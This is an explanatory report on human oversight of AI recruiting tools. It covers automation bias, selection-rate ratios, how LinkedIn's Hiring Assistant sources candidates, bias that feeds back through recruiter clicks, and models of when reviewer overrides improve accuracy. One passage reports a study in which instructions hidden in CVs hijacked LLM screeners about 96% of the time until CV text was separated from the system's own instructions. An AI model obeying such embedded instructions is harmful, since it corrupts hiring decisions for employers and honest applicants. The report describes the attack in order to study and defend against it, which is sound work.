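# Human review in AI recruiting: assisting or replacing people in finding and selecting candidates

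## Recruiting steps, AI's part in them and the forms of human oversight

Recruiting means finding people for a job and choosing among them. Employers do it themselves or pay agencies to do part of it, and both now use AI to write advertisements, search CV databases, and rank, contact and interview applicants. A person usually still makes the final decision. This reviewer sees the AI's recommendation and can accept it or change it, and changing it is called an override. People disagree about whether reviewers make hiring better, worse or no different, and the answer may differ between recruiting steps.

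### One vacancy from job description to hire

Suppose a hospital group needs a payroll specialist. A recruiter and the hiring manager, who will supervise the new employee, agree on what the job requires, and the recruiter writes a job description. Job-matching tools often compare each CV with this description, so an unnecessary requirement can lower the scores of people who could do the work.

The next step is sourcing, which means finding people who may suit the job, including people who have not applied. The recruiter searches CV databases and writes to likely candidates. AI can suggest names or draft the messages, and some newer products, known as sourcing agents, plan and run the searches themselves.

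Screening means deciding which applicants go on to the next step. AI tools often help by ranking applicants in order of a score. The recruiter still makes the decision, but a recruiter with two hours to review 400 CVs will start at the top of the ranking and stop before reaching the end. A rise in unsuitable applications helps explain the pressure to use such tools. In the UK, Hogarth and McCartney (2026) found in *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* that 58% of employers had seen more applications from unsuitable candidates over the past year, while only 33% had seen more from suitable ones.

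Selection covers the remaining decisions about whom to interview, offer the job and hire. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) covers a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, in which 52% of employers already used structured AI interviews. Employers tend to hold these interviews early, where they handle some of the screening, and 54% said the interviews let them evaluate more candidates than they could screen by hand.

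That poll comes from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, and probably overstates how far AI has spread. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, from SHRM, the US professional association for human resources (HR), gives a more conservative figure. In its December 2025 survey of more than 1,700 HR professionals, 27% said their organisations used AI in recruiting, and 39% said they used it anywhere in HR. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Since large employers receive more applications, the share of applicants who encounter an AI tool is probably well above 27%.

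The best breakdown by task comes from an earlier survey of 2,040 HR professionals, which SHRM ran in February 2025 for its *2025 Talent Trends*. In that survey, 66% reported using AI to write job descriptions, 44% to screen résumés, 32% to automate candidate searches and 29% to communicate with applicants. These appear to be shares of organisations that already used AI in recruiting, not of all employers. If so, and if the two surveys can be combined at all, about one in eight US organisations screens résumés with AI and fewer than one in ten uses it to automate candidate searches.

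### When a tool assists a decision and when it makes one

A tool assists a decision when a person considers its output in forming a judgement, and makes the decision when its output takes effect without one. Often the software itself does not determine which of these happens.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a ranking tool at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and also a recruitment agency, where Kaya works. The tool uses the text of a job posting and a CV to predict how well they match, then shows the recruiter the 100 highest-scoring candidates, a list called the slate. Jobindex trained the tool on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted about earlier jobs. Jobindex does not know whom the client companies went on to hire, so the score is at best an indirect guide to who would do the job well.

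The same slate, with the same scores, can be used in two ways. If the company automatically contacts the top 20 people, the tool makes the decision. Kaya and Bogers construct this case as a hypothetical. For each job, they count how many candidates the recruiter really contacted, take that number from the top of the slate, and treat those people as the ones the tool alone would have chosen. In actual practice, the tool assists recruiters, who may look through the slate, open the CVs that interest them, leave people out, and search the database by hand for others before writing to the candidates they have picked.

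Some arrangements fall between assisting recruiters and replacing them. The Jobindex interface lets recruiters contact someone after reading a short search snippet, without opening the CV. A recruiter in a hurry could contact everyone in the first 20 snippets, and the same 20 people would get the same messages as under full automation. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, calls this sort of arrangement "quasi-automation". Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary in England began using in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. This does not prove that they had stopped thinking, since they might have reached the same view alone, but it does mean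 that an outsider can learn very little from their formal authority about how much judgment they used. The EDPS advises that where people rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it ran on its own and build its safeguards accordingly. This is advice on design, and the law has its own tests of what counts as human review.

Even a careful reviewer checks only part of what the tool does. The Jobindex database holds more than 180,000 CVs, and the slate has 100 places. A recruiter who studies all 100 candidates has reviewed the tool's judgement of only those people, unless the recruiter also searches by hand.

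### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human oversight describe the person's position relative to the system's decision cycle. Kaya and Bogers take their version of these terms from *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021), which distinguishes three positions.

With a human in the loop, a person takes part in every decision. In the payroll example, no applicant advances or is rejected until the recruiter has looked at the case. Methnani and colleagues recommend this where conditions are complex or uncertain and the machine performs poorly alone. They also warn that it creates bottlenecks, and that the person may lack the information or the available courses of action to influence each decision. Greenhouse urges employers to add a "human review checkpoint", according to *Human Resources Director*, at which a recruiter reviews the AI's interview scores before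 anyone moves forward or drops out. If the recruiter sees the scores but not the interviews, they have little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

With a human on the loop, the system runs and a person monitors it, stepping in when needed. The standard example is one supervisor watching several assembly robots. In recruiting, the tool might reject everyone under a certain score while a recruiter watches the pass rates and reads a sample of the rejected CVs. This scales much better than having a person approve each decision. But the supervisor has to trust the system about the right amount, because too much trust leads to stepping in too rarely and too little leads to stepping in too often. Mistakes are also harder to notice in recruiting, because a wrongly rejected candidate is not as visible as a part dropped by a robot.

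When a human is out of the loop, the system acts alone. Methnani and colleagues think this is appropriate where people lack the knowledge, expertise or speed to respond well, as when a car must brake to avoid a collision. Hiring has no such emergencies, so any argument for taking people out of the loop in recruiting has to be based on accuracy, consistency or volume. People can still set the conditions under which a fully autonomous system runs, but over time those who no longer do the task lose the skill and awareness they would need to take over when the system fails.

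Kaya and Bogers classify Jobindex as in the loop because its recruiters take part from the analysis of the job advertisement onwards and have final responsibility for whom they contact. The recruiter who contacts 20 people based on their snippets is also in the loop, since the classification doesn't measure how well recruiters do their part. Methnani and colleagues state that human presence alone does not amount to meaningful control. They hold that the system must also respond to the moral reasons relevant to the case, and that the decision must be traceable to a person who knows of the responsibility and accepts it.

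### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Human reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Reviewers may defer to a system because they feel unqualified to contradict something that has processed more data than they have, or because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it turns out to have been right.

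Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Kaya and Bogers cite work by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, who found that recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from AI. This lower trust amounts to aversion only if the recruiters reject advice that would have improved their choices, and establishing that requires knowing which candidates were better.

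For the same reason, the share of recommendations that reviewers override is a poor measure of oversight. A reviewer who overrides 2% of them may be inattentive or may have an excellent tool. A better measure is whether the recommendations reviewers override are the tool's mistakes.

### The selection-rate ratio and the four-fifths rule

A tool or a reviewer may pass over one group more often than another, a mistake that can be seen only across many decisions. The most common measure of it is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

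If 250 men and 150 women apply for the payroll job, and 50 men and 21 women pass screening, the men's selection rate is 50/250, or 20%, and the women's is 21/150, or 14%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 14/20, or 0.70.

As a rule of thumb for US regulators, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets a threshold of four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate. Federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a rate below that as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The women's rate in the example is below the threshold. If the recruiter had looked again and passed three more women, their rate would have been 24/150, or 16%, and the ratio exactly 0.80, which is not below the threshold. When numbers are small, a few people can change the result.

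The ratio between groups' selection rates also compounds across the steps of recruiting, because a group's overall rate is the product of its rates at each step. If women pass screening and then receive offers at 0.85 times the men's rate, each step is above the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. An employer who checks one tool at one step can miss the larger overall gap.

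The ratio does not measure the quality of the selection, and even a lottery would score close to 1. It also depends on who is counted in the pool. Kaya and Bogers use a version that compares men and women within a defined set of candidates. Ideally that set would include only qualified candidates, but in most of their analysis it is every CV online in a given month. They use the 80% line only as an illustration, since it reflects US practice and may not apply in Europe.

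### Three views of what the reviewer is for

Many HR professionals think AI should support human judgement in hiring, not replace it. This view recurs in their comments in SHRM's 2026 report, where one of them listed final candidate evaluations among the tasks that should stay with people. They cite empathy, nuance and the weight of decisions that affect someone's livelihood. They also cite accountability, because an applicant who has been wronged needs somebody to answer for it. Their own work is in question, though that does not make them wrong. Their view also assumes that a recruiter working with AI chooses better or more fairly than the AI would alone, which can be tested.

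On a second view, AI should decide wherever it is more accurate or more consistent than people. If a tool's choices are better on average and reviewers cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, each override is more likely to do harm than good. Recruiters may also misjudge how well AI performs. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a trial with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and more likely to be in the job after 30 days, although about 60% of the recruiters surveyed had expected AI-led interviews to be of lower quality. People made every hiring decision in the trial, however, so it supports using AI to interview applicants but does not show whether AI should decide whom to hire.

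The third view is that nominal human review gives reassurance without protection, because the tool's errors pass through while the employer and the applicants believe that somebody is catching them. The EDPS makes a similar argument and adds that organisations should not use the presence of a person to deflect accountability for what the system does. It points to the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020, when about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group existed, but it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Someone can hold this view together with either of the others. It gives people who want humans to decide a reason to demand reviewers with time, information and authority, and people who want AI to decide a reason to stop paying for reviewers who change nothing.

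## What changes when AI finds candidates as well as ranking them

When a ranking tool places an applicant 390th out of 400, the employer still has the CV, so a recruiter can read it and an auditor can later check whether the low rank made sense. A sourcing agent instead searches a database of people who mostly do not know the job exists, and returns a few of them. When it misses someone suitable, neither that person nor the recruiter finds out, and the employer usually has no record naming them. A reviewer may therefore be unable to correct a bad search, even if they could correct an equally bad ranking.

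### LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, step by step

LinkedIn announced its Hiring Assistant in October 2024 and released it worldwide in September 2025. It is the best-documented sourcing agent and probably one of the most widely used. In an October 2026 press release, LinkedIn said more than 20,000 companies were using its hiring agents and announced Hiring Assistant 2, a free update available to English-language customers from November. The fullest accounts of how the product works are ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025) and ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Built an AI-Powered Hiring Assistant*, which both draw on posts by LinkedIn's engineers. Both are good evidence of how LinkedIn designed the system but weaker evidence of how it behaves.

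The product is a set of smaller agents, with a supervisor agent that passes work between them. They run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Suppose the hospital group's recruiter uses the product to fill the payroll job.

The recruiter first supplies the job description or a link to it. The intake agent confirms the job title, location and seniority, and fills in missing details. It also proposes a list of qualifications based on the description, the recruiter's past successful projects, and LinkedIn's data on employers, jobs and skills. Brandon Hall Group's *LinkedIn's Talent Solution* says the list separates required from preferred qualifications, and that the recruiter can refine them. The recruiter must approve the list before the system evaluates anyone, and LinkedIn runs a safety check on each item.

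A planner then splits the request into smaller tasks, and an executor carries them out. LinkedIn's engineers chose this design over a single continuous loop because LLMs did not follow instructions reliably enough and sometimes made things up. At first, the recruiter can watch the system's reasoning and correct it in conversation. Once the requirements are settled, the system works in the background, overnight if necessary.

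The sourcing agent writes several queries and runs them on a network of more than 1.2 billion profiles. Some queries start from recruiters' past searches. Others use LinkedIn's labour-market data to target, for instance, employers that are laying people off, fast-growing companies or leading schools. At the 2024 launch, SHRM reported that the agent would also be able to find past applicants in the employer's own records.

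*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan et al., 2026) describes LinkedIn's general people search, a separate product from the Hiring Assistant. The search first retrieves a set of profiles, then ranks them with a model trained on relevance and on how users engage with the results. If the Hiring Assistant's search works similarly, a profile that the retrieval stage misses never gets a score, however well it would have ranked.

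An evaluation agent compares each retrieved profile, and the person's CV if there is one, with the approved qualifications and writes a recommendation with supporting evidence. The sourcing agent can use these results to adjust its next query, for example by adding the title "compensation analyst" if people who meet the payroll criteria often call themselves that. The engineers describe this as balancing precision (the candidates suit the job) against "liquidity" (there are enough of them).

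The recruiter then receives the slate, with an explanation for each person. Hiring Assistant 2 also indicates how receptive a person might be. According to *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* (Hutchinson, 2026), the tool infers this from the person's activity on the site, whether they have marked themselves as open to work, and how responsive they are to InMail, LinkedIn's paid messages to people outside one's network.

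The system drafts a message to each candidate. It can also send follow-ups, answer questions about the job and schedule a phone call. Accounts differ on how much of this happens without approval. ZenML describes an agent that writes and sends messages, whereas LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, reported in October 2025 that the product mainly made recommendations and left the user to act on them. Both could be true if the recruiter chooses whom to contact and the agent then handles the correspondence. LinkedIn's vice-president for engineering, Prashanthi Padmanabhan, says in Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time* that the product makes no choices on its own.

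Finally, a learning agent analyses which candidates the recruiter adds to the pipeline or writes to, and a memory agent carries these preferences over to later searches. If the recruiter has already used LinkedIn's recruiting software, the system can learn from that activity before they first use the assistant.

Another agent, TalentScout, focuses more on clarifying the request. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), by its developers, argues that the hard part is establishing what the recruiter wants, not searching. TalentScout asks a limited number of clarifying questions, checks that the resulting requirement makes sense, searches, and then uses evidence to verify that each person meets the requirement. On one request, it found 46 people. A general web agent running on a strong GPT-class model found five, none of them among the 46.

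The developers presumably chose a request that showed their system at its best, so the gap in numbers may not be typical. The lack of overlap is more informative. A recruiter who received only the five names would have had no sign that the other 46 existed. If all five met the requirement, TalentScout's longer list was incomplete too.

### What the recruiter can catch at six control points

A recruiter can influence a sourcing agent at six points but sees much more at some than at others. The table below applies to the Hiring Assistant and, with small changes, to any agent with the same steps.

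| Control point | What the recruiter sees | Errors the recruiter can catch | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The proposed qualifications | A needless requirement, or a missing one | Suitable people who describe the same experience in other words |
| Search and pool | Some of the reasoning, and suggested search routes | The wrong city, job title or industry | People whom no query retrieves |
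| Evaluation rule | An explanation for each recommended person | A misread CV, or evidence that does not support the claim | The same misreading of someone who then scores too low to appear |
| Slate cut-off | Everyone above the line | Unsuitable people on the slate | Suitable people just below the line |
| Message | The draft | Wrong facts, an off-putting tone | Interested people whom the system marks as unlikely to reply |
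| Feedback memory | Suggested changes to the qualifications | A learned requirement that has nothing to do with the job | Changes in who appears that alter no written qualification |

An attentive recruiter can probably do the most good by checking the criteria, because a mistake in them affects every later step. If the hospital asks for an accounting degree that the payroll job does not need, deleting that requirement brings back everyone who lacks the degree. Problems with wording are harder to spot. A job description is partly a "marketing asset" (HR Brew, 2025), and LinkedIn's head of product, Hari Srinivasan, pointed out that its language may not match what people write on their profiles, which narrows the pool. A recruiter can therefore read all the criteria without knowing whom they exclude.

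The recruiter has far less information for judging the search itself. The Hiring Assistant suggests different ways of sourcing candidates, and a recruiter can reject a plan to concentrate on leading schools. But to notice who is missing from the results, the recruiter must already know who ought to be there. The head of HR for Singapore and Malaysia at OKX, a blockchain company, told Computer Weekly that the tool had trouble with "multi-language candidates". A recruiter who knew that market less well might have concluded that few such people were available.

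People who build search systems measure precision, the share of retrieved people who are suitable, and recall, the share of suitable people whom the search retrieves. Recruiters can estimate precision by reading the slate, but they cannot estimate recall because the slate leaves out the suitable people the search missed. Developers can measure recall only on test data in which they already know who is suitable.

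*Mira-Embeddings-V1* (2026) presents a search model for recruiting and treats recall, the share of suitable candidates found, as the main criterion. One stage of training raised recall but lowered precision among the top ten results from 35.77% to 30.77%. A recruiter reading ten names at a time would see one more unsuitable person in every two lists, and could easily overlook the suitable people gained further down. Judging only by the top ten, the recruiter would have preferred the version that found fewer suitable people.

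Explanations make errors in evaluation easier to find, but only for the people on the slate, and they may be unreliable. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four LLMs on 210 CVs for 14 jobs, varying the qualifications in each CV and the form of judgement requested. Scores generally tracked changes in qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did. When a model had to choose between two CVs, its choice depended significantly on which CV came first. The models' decisions also often diverged from the reasons they gave, so a convincing explanation does not prove that the model applied the criteria the recruiter approved.

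Roy and colleagues also hid instructions to the AI inside CVs. Without safeguards, about 96% of these attempts succeeded. Clearly separating the CV text from the system's own instructions reduced this to below 6%. A recruiter might notice that a manipulated CV doesn't deserve its place on the slate, but would not see whom it displaced. The study found little or no bias linked to names, a fault that critics of AI hiring emphasise. LinkedIn uses its own fine-tuned models and tests its products for hidden instructions and demographic bias before release, so the exact rates may not apply to its products.

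Exclusion by the cut-off is easier to deal with, at least in principle, than exclusion by the search. A recruiter can ask for a longer shortlist, or an employer can have someone check a sample of the candidates ranked below the cut-off. Neither measure helps people the search never retrieved.

The message is the most transparent of the six points because the recruiter can read all of it, but the receptiveness indicators affect who receives a message. A good payroll specialist who is content at work and logs in twice a year will look unreceptive. The recruiter may skip that person for someone more active and never learn whether the specialist would have replied.

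In Methnani and colleagues' terms, a recruiter can be in the loop for every message but out of the loop for most of the search.

### The people missing from the slate

An invented example shows how much a perfect reviewer can miss. A database contains 100 women and 100 men who are qualified for a job. The sourcing agent shows the recruiter 50 of the women and 70 of the men. The recruiter recognises that all 120 are qualified and contacts every one of them.

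The recruiter still misses 80 qualified people, 50 women and 30 men. The selection rates are 50/100 for women and 70/100 for men, a ratio of about 0.71, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The whole gap comes from the search. The recruiter accepted everyone on the slate, so a check of those decisions alone would show a ratio of exactly 1.

The recruiter can't reach the missing women by choosing differently from the slate. Leaving out 20 of the men would make the numbers equal, at 50 each, and bring the ratio to 1, but it would also raise the number of qualified people missed from 80 to 100. To find the missing women, the recruiter has to go back to the search, for example by loosening a requirement or looking through the database by hand.

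Careful review would still be useful here, because if the slate had also contained 40 unqualified people, the recruiter would have removed all of them. Review improves a slate's precision but not its recall, since the recruiter can't select qualified people the AI left out.

Suppose the same 200 people had applied for the job, and a tool had ranked 50 of the women and 70 of the men high enough for the recruiter to read. The immediate result is the same, and an overworked recruiter might never open the other 80 CVs. But the employer has all 200 applications, so it can calculate the ratio of 0.71 from its own records and ask somebody to read the 80 CVs to check whether the tool was wrong. The applicants know that they applied and heard nothing, so they can complain, and they may also have a stronger legal position than people who never appeared on a slate.

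When AI sources candidates, the employer does not know that the database contains 100 qualified women. To find out, somebody would have to decide which profiles count as qualified, and then search for them by a method that does not miss the same people the agent misses. LinkedIn could do this with its own data more easily than any employer could.

Recruiters searching by hand miss people too, so none of this makes sourcing agents worse than the recruiters they assist. If the recruiter's own search would have found 40 of the women and 50 of the men, the agent reached 30 more qualified people, including 10 more women. But the ratio would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.71, so an employer that looked only at the ratio would think the agent had made things worse for women.

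Some fairly weak evidence suggests that agents reach people whom recruiters overlook. In a LinkedIn survey reported by Fortune (2026), nearly 60% of recruiters said AI was already helping them find candidates with skills they would not have found otherwise. LinkedIn also publishes a customer story about Insite, a recruiting firm, in which half of the placements made through the Hiring Assistant went to people the team had not known. However, the survey records only what recruiters believe, and the Insite story does not compare the results with a search by hand, which would surely also have found some people the team did not know. Neither source shows which candidates were still missed.

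### How a recruiter's preferences return in later slates

LinkedIn designed the Hiring Assistant to adapt to the person using it. Mark Lobosco, a LinkedIn vice-president, told the recruiting newsletter ERE Weekly that the product improves with use because it learns the recruiter's preferences and "the company hiring patterns". In an example from LinkedIn that Hutchinson quotes, a recruiter asks Hiring Assistant 2 for a product manager. The earlier version would search for product managers, but the new one looks for one who lives near the office, works in retail and has mid-level experience, because the recruiter has hired people like that before.

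This is convenient if the three extra conditions matter for the job. But the recruiter did not ask for them this time, and past hires are a poor guide to what a job requires. The company may have hired from retail because its recruiters knew people there. A preference for people near the office may also exclude some groups more than others, depending on who lives nearby.

The recruiter's habits can influence the search in several other ways. The intake agent consults past successful projects when it proposes qualifications, and the sourcing agent starts some of its queries from past searches. Recruiters can also ask for someone similar to a named person. Josh Bersin's *LinkedIn Enters AI Agent Race With LinkedIn Hiring Assistant* (2024) gives the example "find me a candidate like Joe", which makes the system analyse Joe's role, skills and experience. If Joe got the job partly through a biased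 decision, a search for more people like him can repeat that bias.

Recruiters influence which candidates the system recommends, and their everyday clicks are the hardest form of this influence to notice. ZenML reports that the system learns from every click, shortlisting and message, treating contact with a candidate as strong positive evidence and recommending more people who fit the pattern.

Suppose a recruiter sees a slate of 50 women and 50 men, all equally qualified, and contacts 40% of the women (20) and 60% of the men (30) without noticing the difference. The system then gives each new slate of 100 the same mix of women and men as the group the recruiter last contacted, so the second slate has 40 women and 60 men. If the recruiter keeps contacting women and men at the same rates, the third slate has about 31 women and the fourth about 23. The number of women contacted falls from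 20 on the first slate to nine on the fourth.

The recruiter's bias stays the same from the first slate to the fourth. An auditor who looked at any one slate would find the same ratio of women's contact rate to men's, 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. But if half of the qualified people in the database are women, the ratio for the search and the review together falls from 0.67 on the first slate to about 0.20 on the fourth. The recruiter sees the AI system recommend more and more men and may take this as independent support for their own judgement, even though the recommendations largely reflect that judgement.

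The example is deliberately extreme. No published account of the Hiring Assistant suggests that it copies proportions in this way, and a real system also gives weight to the written qualifications. But the effect could occur without data on anyone's sex. Previous employers, career gaps and job titles differ between men and women on average, so a system that learned to prefer some of them could shift the mix of men and women it finds without anyone intending it.

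An unbiased recruiter may not correct the problem either. The faultless recruiter in the earlier example contacted all 50 women and all 70 men on the slate. A system that learns from contacts would treat those contacts as approval of the mix it had offered, and it would get no feedback on the people it had left out.

LinkedIn's safeguards each cover part of the problem. The recruiter has to approve any change the learning agent proposes to a written qualification, so a recruiter could refuse "works in retail" as a requirement. But ZenML also describes candidate recommendations that update dynamically from the recruiter's behaviour, and the order of candidates can change while the list of qualifications stays the same. LinkedIn also keeps each recruiter's memory separate and does not use it to train LLMs, which should stop one person's bias from spreading to other customers. But any distortion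 then occurs in thousands of small, separate histories, where it is hard to detect statistically. Testing for demographic bias before release cannot find a preference that the product later learns from a particular recruiter.

If a recruiter repeatedly turns down people who have never worked with hospital shift pay, the agent can learn from that feedback a relevant requirement that nobody wrote down. LeadDev reports that the assistant asks why a candidate is not a good fit, which gives it more useful feedback than a rejection alone. Recruiters who deliberately contact people with unusual careers should also see more of them. But the agent can't tell from a click alone whether a recruiter is applying knowledge of the job or acting on a prejudice, and asking for reasons helps only if recruiters know their real reasons and give them.

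### LinkedIn's figures on time, profiles and replies

LinkedIn's claims about time saved have changed a good deal. In April 2025, Fortune reported that 40 of the first 55 customers said they had saved at least an hour per role. By September, according to HR Brew, LinkedIn's figure was more than four hours per role, based on early use by more than 500 companies and 8,000 users. Noon, which sells a competing product, notes that LinkedIn's product page listed 1.5 hours earlier in 2026 but no figure on 2 November. The pilot customers may have saved more time than ordinary users do, or LinkedIn may have changed its method.

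The product still seems likely to save some time, since it does work that recruiters used to do by hand. OKX reported saving about six to eight hours. ERE Weekly pointed out that LinkedIn's pilot figures came from the company itself, but it also spoke to several heads of recruiting who used the product. They were largely positive, and their main complaint was cost.

The figures for profiles reviewed are larger and harder to interpret. LinkedIn reported reductions of 62% in the pilot, 81% in a May 2026 announcement that appeared in HR Tech Feed's *LinkedIn announces new model enhancements for Hiring Assistant*, and 83% in the October press release. These do not form a trend, because the measure changed. According to ERE Weekly, the pilot measured profiles viewed per accepted InMail, while the later figures count the profiles a recruiter reviews to find a qualified match. The pilot measure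 also improves when more people accept messages. The same pilot reported a 69% higher acceptance rate, which would cut profiles viewed per accepted message by about 41% even if recruiters viewed as many profiles as before.

When recruiters review fewer profiles, there is also less human review. With an 83% reduction, a recruiter who used to look at 100 profiles to find a match now looks at 17. This is a clear gain if the other 83 were a waste of time, but the figure doesn't show whether they were.

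Fortune's early report said candidates accepted 36% of messages sent with the Hiring Assistant, compared with 28% without it, an increase of eight percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. Later announcements gave relative increases of between 66% and 73%, but not the acceptance rates themselves.

A gap of this size can arise even if the tool has no effect. Suppose payroll clerks accept 40% of recruiters' messages and surgeons accept 20%, whether the agent or a recruiter finds them. Recruiters use the agent mostly for clerks, who receive 80% of its messages but only 40% of the messages sent after a manual search. The agent's acceptance rate is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%, or 36%, and the rate for manual sourcing is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%, or 28%. These job categories are invented, and the tool may well have helped. But recruiters chose when to use it, and early customers are unlikely to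 be typical employers, so the comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of who used it and when.

Even a real increase in replies would not mean that the candidates were better. People who are unhappy at work or unemployed are more likely to answer a recruiter, but this has little to do with how well they would do the job. Hiring Assistant 2 now shows recruiters signs that a candidate is receptive, so they can raise their acceptance rate just by writing to people who tend to reply.

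The October press release has two figures that seem closer to measuring candidate quality. Recruiters are four times as likely to contact candidates the Hiring Assistant found as those found by traditional methods, and applicants it rates as top matches are 2.6 times as likely to get an interview as those it rates lower. But in both cases the recruiters could presumably see the AI's recommendation when they decided, so the figures would be high whether they recognised good candidates or followed the AI without checking.

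To find out whether a sourcing agent leads to better hires, an employer would have to randomly assign some vacancies to recruiters using the agent and others to recruiters searching by hand, so that the two sets of jobs and recruiters were similar on average. The employer would then compare how well the new employees performed and how long they stayed, ideally using ratings from managers who did not know which method had found each employee. Most vacancies produce a single hire, so the trial would need many vacancies and probably a year or more to produce useful results.

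## When a reviewer makes AI recommendations more accurate

A reviewer can't recover candidates the search never found, but can improve the recommendations it makes. Whether a review helps depends on which recommendations the reviewer overrides. The better the tool, the more selective the reviewer has to be about overriding it.

### The override condition

Suppose a tool says yes or no to each applicant and is wrong at a rate e. The reviewer overrides its wrong recommendations at a rate h and its right ones at a rate f. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, and overriding a right one always gives the wrong decision. Review therefore changes accuracy by

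e × h − (1 − e) × f.

This is positive only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. For a tool that is right 75% of the time, (1 − e)/e is 0.75/0.25, or 3, so the reviewer must be more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. For a tool that is right 85% of the time, the figure is 5.7, and for one that is right 95% of the time, it is 19.

If 1,000 people apply for the payroll job and the tool is 75% accurate, it makes 250 wrong recommendations and 750 right ones. A recruiter who overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones corrects 150 mistakes but introduces 150 new ones, so accuracy stays at 75%. If the tool is 85% accurate, the same recruiter corrects 90 of 150 mistakes but wrongly overrides 170 of 850 right recommendations, so accuracy falls to 77%. The recruiter is just as discerning in the second case but has fewer mistakes to correct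 and more right recommendations to override.

In other words, more than half of all overrides must be corrections for accuracy to improve. In the second case, only 90 of 260 were. An employer could check this directly if it knew which applicants were suitable, but it rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an employer thinks that rejecting a good applicant is five times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one, overriding a "no" is worthwhile whenever the chance that the applicant is good exceeds one in six. The condition also assumes that the reviewer sees every recommendation, but a reviewer given a sourcing agent's slate sees only the candidates the agent selected.

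A reviewer who ignores the tool and always relies on their own judgement replaces its accuracy with theirs, which helps only if they are more accurate than the tool. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a hospital tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who are right 80% of the time. To improve on the tool, the doctors would have to recognise its mistakes well enough to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong diagnosis as a right one. If they are right 80% of the time whether or not the tool is, and override it whenever they disagree, the ratio is only 0.8/0.2, or 4. These doctors would have to accept the tool's diagnosis in most disagreements.

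### When private information is enough

A recruiter who is less accurate than the tool overall can still make its recommendations more accurate by using information the tool lacks. The Jobindex tool uses only the job posting and the CV. A recruiter may also have spoken to the candidate, or may know that the hiring manager's real requirement is missing from the posting.

Suppose the payroll tool assesses 1,000 applicants with 85% accuracy, and 40 of its 150 mistakes are recommending people whose CVs mention payroll but who have only checked timesheets. The recruiter phones the recommended candidates, asks what they did, and overrides the tool only in those 40 cases, which raises accuracy to 89%. The recruiter doesn't need to be a better judge of applicants in general, or even to have an opinion about most of them.

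The recruiter can easily lose this gain by also overriding recommendations based on a general impression. If they override another 100 this way, and are right about 30 and wrong about 70, accuracy falls back to 85%. Besides having private information, the recruiter has to recognise when it applies and otherwise follow the tool's advice.

### Dell'Acqua's model of effort

So far h and f have been fixed, but a recruiter may check less carefully when the tool is good. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a Harvard Business School working paper, presents a model in which, for this reason, a recruiter makes worse decisions with a more precise tool.

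In the model, a candidate is either good or poor, and the AI gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have the probability density a × s^(a−1), where a is the AI's precision, and poor candidates' scores have the mirror image, a × (1 − s)^(a−1). When a = 1, every score is equally likely for both groups, so the scores can't be used to tell them apart. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and poor candidates' near 0.

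The recruiter sees the score and works out the posterior, meaning the probability that the candidate is good given that score. If good and poor candidates are equally common to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

posterior = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)).

A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0. The recruiter can learn the truth for certain through effort, which reduces the value of a right decision to 1 − C, where C is between 0 and 1/2. Without effort, the recruiter picks the likelier answer, and the expected value is the probability that it is right. Effort is therefore worthwhile only when the posterior, the probability that the candidate is good given the score, lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, the recruiter looks into a candidate only when this probability is between 20% and 80%.

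The case a = 2 is the easiest to follow because the posterior then equals the score. The recruiter rejects everyone below 0.2 and accepts everyone above 0.8 without checking, then checks everyone in between and makes no mistakes. A good candidate scores below x with probability x^a, so 0.2², or 4%, of good candidates are wrongly rejected. By symmetry, 4% of poor candidates are wrongly accepted. The joint accuracy of the recruiter and the AI is therefore 96.0%.

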